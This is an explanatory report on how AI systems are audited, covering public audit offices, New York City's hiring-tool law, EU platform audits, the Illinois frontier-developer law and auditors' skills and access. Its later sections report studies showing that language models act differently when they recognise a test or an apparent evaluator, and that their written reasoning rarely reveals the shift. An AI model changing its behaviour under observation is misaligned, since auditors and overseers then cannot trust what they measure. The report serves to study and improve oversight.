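By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, so an existing safety regulator can handle AI products in large numbers. The count is weaker evidence of how well the regulator examines them. Comparing a new device with an older one is quick, but it can let a weakness pass from one product to the next. If both the new and the older software read images from old machines poorly, showing that their overall performance matches would not reveal the problem.

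### How a national audit office examines an algorithm

Governments also use AI that no certifier approves. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, has probably done the best-known work on auditing such systems. Each year, the Court checks whether each ministry spent money according to the rules, organised its work properly and achieved its policy aims (Irrgang (2021), in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*). An algorithm that helps award housing benefit could fail on all three counts, by paying people who do not qualify, exposing applicants' data to the wrong staff and refusing tenants whom parliament meant to help.

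The Court needed criteria before it could audit such a system. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote one with the help of many government organisations. It published the result in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021), after trying it out on three algorithms. The framework looks at an algorithm from five perspectives:

| Perspective | What an auditor might ask about a housing benefit algorithm |
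|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Who is responsible if it makes a mistake? |
| Model and data | Do its results match the benefit rules, and are the income records correct? |
| Privacy | Does it use only the personal data it needs? |
| IT controls | Can former employees still log in and change it? |
| Ethics | Does it treat some groups worse, and can tenants find out why it refused them? |

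Several of these questions have little to do with AI, which is a strength of the method because even a fair model is no use to a tenant if a former employee can alter it. An auditor can also answer many of the questions with interviews, documents and access records, so the office does not need a team of machine-learning researchers for every audit.

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit audited nine algorithms, which it chose from a range of government organisations using a risk analysis (Netherlands Court of Audit, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). Some were simple, such as one that helps send traffic fines to the right address. Others, including one for housing benefit, made decisions partly automatically. Six of the nine did not meet all the basic requirements (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*,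 2022). Because the Court did not choose the nine at random, the result does not mean that two-thirds of the government's algorithms would fail.

Two of the organisations that fell short had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, could not check for itself whether its algorithm assessed passport photographs correctly, so it might not have known if, for example, the algorithm rejected photographs of people with darker skin more often.

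The Netherlands Court of Audit also considered what happened after the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. Staff had more work to do by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. A specialist hired to test the algorithm would have had no particular reason to examine what replaced it, but a programme auditor is responsible for auditing the whole service.

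### From nine algorithms to 433

In a much broader audit published in October 2024, the Court found that Dutch government organisations were using or had tested 433 AI systems and had not properly assessed the dangers of about half of them, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). About 120 systems were in regular use and 167 were experiments. Only 5% were listed in the government's public register of algorithms. Most organisations used three systems or fewer, but the police used 23 (NL Times, 2024).

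This audit found that the government did not know the risks of much of its own AI, which no examination of a single model could have revealed. The Court could discover this because the law entitles it to information from every ministry, whereas a private AI auditor sees only the systems that a client chooses to show it.

The broad audit was also much shallower, since counting systems and asking about risk assessments does not show whether the systems work. If the Court used the detailed method on nine algorithms a year, as it did in 2022, it would need 48 years to examine 433. It would have to concentrate on the riskiest, such as those that affect people's income or liberty, and leave most of the others to the agencies' own auditors.

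The Court makes recommendations to ministers and parliament, but it cannot order an agency to fix or stop using an algorithm. The register suggests that publicity alone has a limited effect. The government set it up so that citizens could look up its algorithms, but agencies still left out most of their AI systems. Public reporting at least revealed the omission, which a confidential audit for the same agencies would not have done.

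### The American framework and a case that used it

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, built its own criteria at about the same time. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) groups recommended practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and draws on a forum of experts from government, industry and non-profits. GAO wrote it for both agencies that use AI and their auditors. In *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, an article in the public auditors' magazine INTOSAI Journal, GAO presented the framework to other countries' audit offices as a practical blueprint.

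GAO later applied the framework to a Department of Homeland Security tool that looks for personal information in cyber-threat data. GAO checked 11 practices and reported in February 2024 that the department had fully implemented four. For example, the department had not documented where the tool's training data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable. GAO also found that the department's public inventory of AI listed a cybersecurity system that was not AI. It made eight recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them.

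This is a good result for an integrated audit. The auditors had access, found specific faults, published them and got a commitment to fix them. However, most findings concerned missing documents and procedures. The report did not establish how often the tool overlooked someone's personal information, which is what the people described in the data would most want to know.

Such audits also struggle to keep up with agencies' growing use of AI. GAO reported in July 2025 that the number of generative AI uses at 11 federal agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. An audit that took a year to plan and write could easily cover only a small part of what an agency was using by the time the report came out. GAO's chief data scientist, Ariga (2023), told the Senate that robust independent audits of government AI were important, but that agencies had trouble hiring and keeping people with digital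 skills.

### When a vendor holds the model

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint white paper, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, to help public auditors examine AI in more technical depth. First published in 2020, it covers an AI project from its purpose and data to the model's performance, fairness and daily use. For a more thorough audit, it suggests that auditors rerun the model or build a simpler version to compare with it. They would need to understand the code and use much the same software as the developers.

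Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to choose 1,000 claimants for a fraud investigation, and the investigators find 100 cases of fraud. The auditors could build a simple model that uses only income and past errors. If 95 of the 1,000 claimants it picks committed fraud, the agency may have little reason to keep a complicated model that nobody can explain to the people under investigation. For a fair comparison, the auditors would need outcomes for the claimants the simple model picked, perhaps from a random sample of past investigations.

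The white paper also warns that public bodies often lack the skills to develop AI, so they buy it from consultants or software companies. They may then use a system they do not understand well enough to run or to check that it complies with the law. The Dutch passport office was in roughly this position.

An audit office's legal powers are strongest against the government agency it audits. If a vendor keeps the code and training data, the agency may have nothing useful to hand over. The auditors can still run test cases through the system and compare its past decisions with actual outcomes, but they cannot easily find out why the system made a mistake or whether the vendor has recently changed the model. Agencies could avoid much of this problem by writing the auditors' right of access into the purchase contract.

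The AI Act should eventually help, because it will require providers of high-risk systems to document them. But for high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start to apply, European public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. Even after that date, the provider of a system that decides on benefits will generally check its own compliance, so a programme audit may be the only time anyone from outside examines the system.

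## Laws and pledges that require separate AI audits

Some lawmakers have created new audits for algorithms instead of expanding existing ones. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms since 2024, so results are now available for both laws. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

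### How New York City measures bias

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias in the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The rules reproduced with the law disqualify auditors who helped to build, sell or use the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a direct or material financial interest in either. They do not require auditors to hold a professional qualification.

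The audit centres on a figure called the impact ratio. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one. These figures come from the city's own worked example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
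| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though a rejected candidate's lawyer might use the figure as evidence.

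The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the city's example, the lowest ratio for race and sex combined is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 who applied, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids swings like this but can also hide a real problem. Auditors could leave out Native American women here, even though they are the only group below 0.8.

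When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 18 of them are men, women are a ninth as likely as men to get an interview. An audit that follows the city's rules would not detect this disparity.

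### What employers published

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early test of the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. Of the 391 employers in the study, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice about their tool. The sample came from employers that had hired Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence about jobs in places such as warehouses or restaurants.

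These numbers do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgment. The law does not cover an employer that gives the tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight, even if it covers a competitor that uses the same tool. Outsiders cannot see these weights, so they cannot tell a violation from an exemption, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

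Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but employers may have published mainly the favorable audits. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, hiring tools violate the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8, and the researchers could not establish why.

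An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it. The published ratio would be evidence in a discrimination case, which could cost much more than $547,500, the maximum fine for a violation on every day of a year.

A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found more low ratios. It covered the 116 audits the researchers could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. The difference from the earlier result is smaller than it looks, because each audit reports many ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%.

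Missing data makes even the good ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and several audits lacked this information for more applicants than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could change the results. Their method can be applied to the city's example, in which the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown race or sex:

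- **If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all**, it selected 170 of 640 Black applicants, or 26.6%. The impact ratio falls from 0.84 to 0.51.
- **If all 250 were Black and the tool selected them all**, it selected 420 of 640, or 65.6%. The ratio rises to 1.27.

Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios the researchers examined could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that neither extreme is likely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for an audit meant to detect bias.

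The rules allow test data when an employer has too little real data. Some auditors used randomly generated scores for this, which cannot be used to measure how a tool treats people. Employers can also share an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool. Candidates often cannot tell how much of that data, if any, came from the employer they are applying to.

In Wright and colleagues' survey, one employer that used automated hiring tools elsewhere had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is the clearest sign that the law changed anyone's behaviour. The choice may not have helped applicants, because recruiters can discriminate too, and the law does not require anyone to calculate a recruiter's impact ratio. Other employers may have fixed or dropped a biased tool after an audit, but the public record would not show it.

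### A public auditor examines the enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The state Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

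The department also relied on complaints, which often did not reach it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including training staff and asking some employers to demonstrate their tools.

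The Comptroller's review was a programme audit. Largely by making phone calls and rereading reports, a traditional public auditor found that a law on specialised AI audits was working badly. This supports having both kinds of auditor, since the specialist AI auditors had no reason to check whether the city was answering complaints.

The law also separates the audit from the people best placed to act on it. The city agency can fine an employer that does not publish its impact ratios, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main federal enforcer of employment discrimination law, would not ordinarily see them. An audit within the Commission's own investigations would avoid this gap, although the Commission also mostly responds to complaints.

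Enforcement may become tougher. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. More inspections could uncover missing audits, but the law would still set no minimum impact ratio and cover the same tools.

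### The European Union's platform audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing the risks it poses to society. Several of these duties cover AI systems, such as the algorithms that recommend posts or target advertising. But the law firm Cooley notes that the Act is not specific to AI, so these are better described as separate audits of platforms than as specialised AI audits.

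Accounting firms did most of the work. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists who audited eight social media platforms in the first round:

| Auditor | Platforms |
|---|---|
| EY | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat |
| KPMG | TikTok |
| Deloitte | LinkedIn |
| FTI Consulting | X |

Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm that also audits hiring tools in New York, examined Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* points out that many of the accounting firms already had relationships with the platforms.

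The first results were more critical than New York's. Auditors examined 19 services in 2024, and every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). KPMG (2025) found that every report contained a positive opinion with comments, a negative opinion or a disclaimer, which is an auditor's refusal to give an opinion.

Most of the individual opinions were nonetheless positive. An auditor gives an opinion on each duty, so a platform can meet most of them and still have a negative conclusion in its report. If an auditor checked 40 duties and the platform failed 10% of them, the report would contain 36 passes and four failures. KPMG (2026) compared the opinions in the first two years:

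| Opinion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

This could mean that the platforms fixed problems their auditors had found. They have a reason to, because under Article 37 a platform with a less than positive report must set out within a month how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. But the auditors could also have become more lenient or interpreted the duties differently. KPMG is also one of the auditors. The figures count auditors' opinions rather than improvements confirmed by testing the platforms.

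X's change of auditor makes the comparison even harder. FTI Consulting's first report on X was relatively critical, with negative opinions even on matters that the European Commission was already investigating, including how X managed risks to society. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes this as a break with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through their industry coalition. X then changed auditors for the second round, while the other platforms kept theirs. Some of the drop in negative opinions could therefore have come from replacing one strict auditor.

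KPMG reported that the Commission's investigations also limited auditors' overall conclusions in the second year. Auditors have good reason to be cautious, since the Commission may have evidence they lack. But the Commission tends to investigate the most serious suspected problems, so the audits are least useful to readers on those problems.

Critics also found that auditors applied different standards to the same duty. Under Article 26(2), a platform must let users, such as paid influencers, declare that a post is advertising. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the reports on eight platforms and found that the auditors judged all eight compliant, although they interpreted the duty differently and checked it with varying rigour. The auditors' experience was mostly in financial and sustainability audits, which did not necessarily prepare them for questions like this one.

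Part of the difficulty is how the auditors gathered their evidence. To check that Facebook did not target advertising at people by religion or ethnicity, EY described the company's internal processes for preventing it. This is useful for showing that Facebook has a procedure. To help show whether the procedure works, an auditor could also have set up test accounts with different apparent religions and compared the advertisements they received.

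The DSA Observatory's reviewer found the first reports repetitive and not very ambitious, though they ran to hundreds of pages. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who examined how auditors checked three duties related to algorithms, observed that little is known about how well current practice ensures compliance. The EU audits have at least put negative findings about very large companies on the public record, which New York's law has rarely done, but it is still unclear whether users are any safer.

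### What Illinois will require

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the state's law on frontier developers, in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Later training counts towards the computing threshold. For example, a developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. A developer that built an equally capable model with computing power below that threshold would not be subject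 to the audit requirement.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law takes effect in January 2027, but some duties start later. From January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor every year to check that it has complied. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

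The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a developer whose chatbot encouraged some users to harm themselves.

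Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had brought in such experts could qualify, so the separate audit that the law requires doesn't have to be done by a separate profession. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the results.

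The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who had to compare hundreds of test records from memory would probably make mistakes.

In the report, the auditor must say whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The auditor must also describe their methods, the information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

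**Who reads the report.** Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, so the officials who enforce the law may know less about a serious weakness than the auditor does, unless they obtain the full report some other way.

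Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. The penalty for skipping an audit could still be more than Brundage and colleagues expect a level 1 audit to cost, and skipping one would attract unwelcome attention.

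Illinois has avoided one of New York City's main problems. From January 2027, large developers must file a statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have done so. Outsiders will be able to see if a listed developer hasn't posted an audit report. A developer also can't leave the law's scope just by changing how much weight it gives to a model's output.

Illinois's law still allows undemanding policies, because each developer writes the framework that the auditor will judge it against. The law lists ten subjects the framework must address but sets few limits on how it addresses them. If a developer set its danger threshold so high that no current model could reach it, the auditor could criticise this but might still have to report that the developer complied.

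Anthropic's accidental break-ins earlier in 2026 would probably not have counted as critical safety incidents under the Illinois law, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt to deceive it. But the framework must cover internal use of models, so an auditor could have asked how the company kept models under control during tests. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first report might not appear until late 2028 or later, and nobody can judge the law's effect on developers until then.

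### How California and New York differ

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share many requirements. According to Cooley, these include a published framework, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, and each state's attorney general enforces its law. Both states expect developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, but neither law requires an independent audit of whether the developer complied.

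The California and Illinois laws differ in how an attorney general would discover a broken promise. If a developer in California said that it tested every model for dangerous abilities and then skipped a test, officials would probably learn about it only from an employee or after an incident. California protects whistleblowers partly for this reason. In Illinois, an auditor would check every year whether the developer had kept its promises, even if no one had complained.

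Cooley also warns developers that an audit report could guide regulators and be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and suggests that they review how legal privilege applies to the audit. These risks give developers an incentive to keep findings private, and the same incentive may have kept New York employers from posting their results. Illinois reduces it by requiring publication of every report, but developers' lawyers will probably have considerable influence over what is redacted.

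### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company sets technical safety controls, an internal team monitors its models, an outside auditor checks them, and an independent board committee reviews whether the company has complied. This is similar to how a company's accounts pass through managers, outside accountants and an audit committee.

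The September text had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
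| End of December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans, and by when |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The auditor is due a month before the internal standards, so at first it may have no agreed standards to audit against. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, which leaves it little to review. These problems may be temporary, and an auditor who arrives early could help improve the standards.

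The larger problem is that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for an auditor to finish. The December list also does not specify which models the auditor will examine, what access it will have, how independent it must be or whether the public will see its findings. A company could truthfully say it had hired an external auditor whether it commissioned a year-long investigation or a two-week review of its documents.

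Still, the accord could produce evidence about frontier audits well before Illinois does. So far it has produced promises and a timetable. The first useful signs would be the auditors' names and contract terms. A published finding that led a company to delay a model or change a safeguard would be much better evidence than the signing itself.

### The proposals in Congress

OpenAI backs a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, while Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft had become law by early December.

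Licensing would let a public body reject unqualified evaluators and remove those who did poor work. New York City's experience supports this, since the city required no qualifications and some auditors tested hiring tools with random numbers. Europe's experience suggests that licensing is not enough, because auditors there disagreed about what a platform's duty on influencer advertising meant, even though EY, Deloitte and KPMG already work in a heavily licensed profession. Licensing would do more good if the law also specified what auditors must test and which results were unacceptable.

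Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it. The wording matters because Illinois accepts a federal substitute for its own law only if the substitute requires equally strict audits, but Congress could override the Illinois law without meeting that condition. If Congress did so before 2028, it could end the first American law to require audits of frontier developers before any audit under that law was completed.

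## Who has the skill and the access to audit AI

Illinois will let an accounting firm audit a frontier developer if the firm brings in experts on model safety, so the state has not settled which profession should lead. One view is that accountants, certifiers and public auditors already know how to gather evidence and defend a conclusion, and can learn about AI or hire people who understand it. The other is that the worst faults in an AI system are ones that someone outside the field would not think to look for, so it is quicker to teach AI specialists how to audit. Even a good auditor from either group may find very little without good access to the system and the people who built it.

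### What each group lacks

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares the kinds of firm that could check whether a frontier developer follows its own safety policy. Its ratings are judgments about each kind of firm's experience and aren't based on testing the firms' work. The Big Four are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| | Big Four | AI evaluation firms, such as METR | AI audit firms, such as Holistic AI | Security audit firms |
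|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI expertise** | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| **Risk management** | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Compliance reviews** | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Public reputation** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Handling sensitive information** | High | Medium | Low | High |

The low rating for evaluation firms on compliance reviews is probably a little out of date, because METR has since reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. But most AI specialists still work without the rules that govern a financial audit. Those rules cover how much evidence a conclusion needs and how to record it, so that a colleague who never met the client can follow the reasoning. A second senior auditor reviews the audit of a public company before the firm signs its opinion. The PCAOB may inspect the work later, and investors who relied on a careless audit can sue.

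These habits matter in AI testing too. Suppose a researcher gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous chemical but keeps no record of the 200 earlier attempts that failed. The finding is real, but nobody can tell whether an ordinary user could get the same answer by accident or would need days of skilled work.

Desai (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors in an opinion piece on the White House accord in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if accreditation became compulsory, but the question is fair. An AI specialist who does poor work today may lose clients but doesn't answer to any equivalent of the PCAOB.

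Accounting's approach to liability is harder to apply to AI audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than the developers they would examine, so one lawsuit could cost much more than the audit earned. Auditors might then refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

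The main thing established auditors lack is knowledge of how models behave. An accountant could check the paperwork carefully, confirm that a developer ran a safety test on the right version and that the right manager signed the result, and still not realise that weak prompts had made the model look harmless.

### Results that depend on the test

Suppose a hiring tool rejects everyone with a long career gap and selects half of the other applicants. One auditor tests it with invented pairs of applicants who differ only in sex, and finds that the tool treats men and women identically. Another auditor uses the records of 200 men and 200 women who applied. Twenty of the men and 60 of the women have a long career gap, so the tool selects 90 men and 70 women. The impact ratio for women is 70 divided by 90, or 0.78, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

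Both results are correct. The first auditor showed that the tool does not respond to an applicant's sex, and the second showed that its rule on gaps puts women at a disadvantage. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) makes a similar point about New York City's hiring law, which lets auditors construct test data in several ways that could produce very different results. A good statistician at an accounting firm could handle this problem, so it is only a modest argument for AI specialists.

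Language models are harder to test, because they may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In Anthropic's automated tool, Petri, one model plays the auditor and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. To measure how realistic these tests were, Anthropic showed a third model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which looked more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the test about half the time. It picked the test 4.6% of the time at first, and 32.8% after the auditing model received real instructions, tools and code.

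Even that measurement depends on how the researchers set it up. *Measuring eval awareness* reports that the same judge favoured whichever transcript came second, and that swapping the order moved the test's average score by 30 to 43 percentage points. An auditor would need to know about this bias to balance it out by showing the judge every pair in both orders.

Systems can also change after a good test. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within 24 hours of its release in 2016, Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Auditors who tested it the day before its release would have learned little about how it would come to behave. Most current products do not learn from users this directly, but frequent updates raise the same problem.

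### Models that respond to who is asking

In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce published evidence that models also behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, tested Claude with 280 user identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers as the first group
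- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the general public.

The researchers put each user's name, e-mail address and occupation where the coding tool Claude Code normally shows such details to the model. For each identity, they gave Claude the same four tasks, with about 100 items per task: predicting whether it would stick to a choice in an ethical dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading an answer and responding to borderline harmful requests.

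The average effects were small. Compared with the general public, the well-known AI figures made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. Claude's grades were also 0.11 points lower out of 10.

Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its predictions fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment, and thought the behaviour was almost certainly an accident of training.

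They then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Stated confidence fell in 22 of them, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. The models' written reasoning was little help in detecting this shift in the newest models. The user's identity came up in 64% of reasoning records from GLM-4.6, an older Chinese model, but in less than 3% of those from the latest Claude and GPT models, though their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

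The study mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they graded answers. It found no significant drop in outright refusals, and it did not test whether a model hides a dangerous ability from an auditor. The researchers also chose tasks that had shown an effect in a small pilot and dropped several that had not, including one in which the model judged whether another model had cheated. The effect is real, but it is probably less common across all tasks than the published results suggest. When the test was repeated with the full list of identities on a different model, GLM-5.2, Askell ranked only 45th for overall effect, so an auditor could not simply avoid a fixed list of names.

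Cen and Alur argued in 2024 that testing an AI hiring tool is easier than testing human recruiters, who can pretend to be fair while an auditor is watching. They considered the results of AI tests "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. That claim is still reasonable for a loan model that sees only income, debts and payment history, but it is too strong for a language model that can see the auditor's e-mail address, since the model could recognize the test and behave differently.

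An auditor can respond by running the same tests under several ordinary identities and comparing the results. An unknown accountant logging in under their own name might even see more typical behaviour than a famous safety researcher would. But the researcher is more likely to know that the comparison is necessary.

### What each kind of access can establish

The hiring tool also shows why auditors ask for different kinds of access. Suppose its vendor has never mentioned the rule on career gaps.

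| Access | What the auditor could do | What the auditor could conclude | What might stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outputs only** | Submit pairs of invented applicants who differ only in having a gap | The tool rejects people because of the gap | Where the rule came from |
| **Internals** | Examine the model, its training data and the goal it was trained to meet | The tool probably learned the rule from an employer's past decisions | Whether anyone at the vendor knew |
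| **Documents** | Read test reports and release records | The vendor found the problem in March and released the tool in April | Why it went ahead, and whether the records are complete |
| **Staff** | Interview the engineers and the manager who approved the release | The manager feared losing a large customer | Whether that account is true, until the auditor checks it |

Cen and Alur consider access to outputs the minimum for a meaningful audit. Auditors cannot tell how a system behaves from its training data alone, because developers can build very different models from the same data. Cen and Alur compare testing outputs to crash-testing a car, and say that adding access to the model's learned parameters is like also inspecting every part.

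An auditor who sees only a system's outputs may still miss the most useful fact. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017 Facebook began to weight emoji reactions five times as heavily as "likes" in one of the formulas behind its news feed. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. An outsider studying the feed might have noticed an increase in angry posts, but would have had to see the formula to ask why an angry reaction counted for five likes.

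Established auditors are used to working with documents and interviews, while specialists are better suited to testing outputs and examining a system's internals. The kind of access a law or contract grants therefore affects which profession can do the work well. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues expect all four kinds of access to widen at higher assurance levels.

Wider access also gives auditors more opportunity to misuse what they learn. *Third-party compliance reviews* describes an insider at Amazon Web Services who spotted a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to reach sensitive data at the bank Capital One. Developers can reduce this risk by vetting auditors and logging every file they open. Big Four firms already work this way for banks and defence clients, and technical skill does not replace that advantage.

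### Why auditors need to talk to people

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks debates about access focus too much on data. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he said that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

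One auditor would need about eight working years to read a million documents at a minute each. An engineer who knows the system could point to the ten that matter, or explain that a test in the official records stopped running months ago. Employees also sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers, according to *Third-party compliance reviews*.

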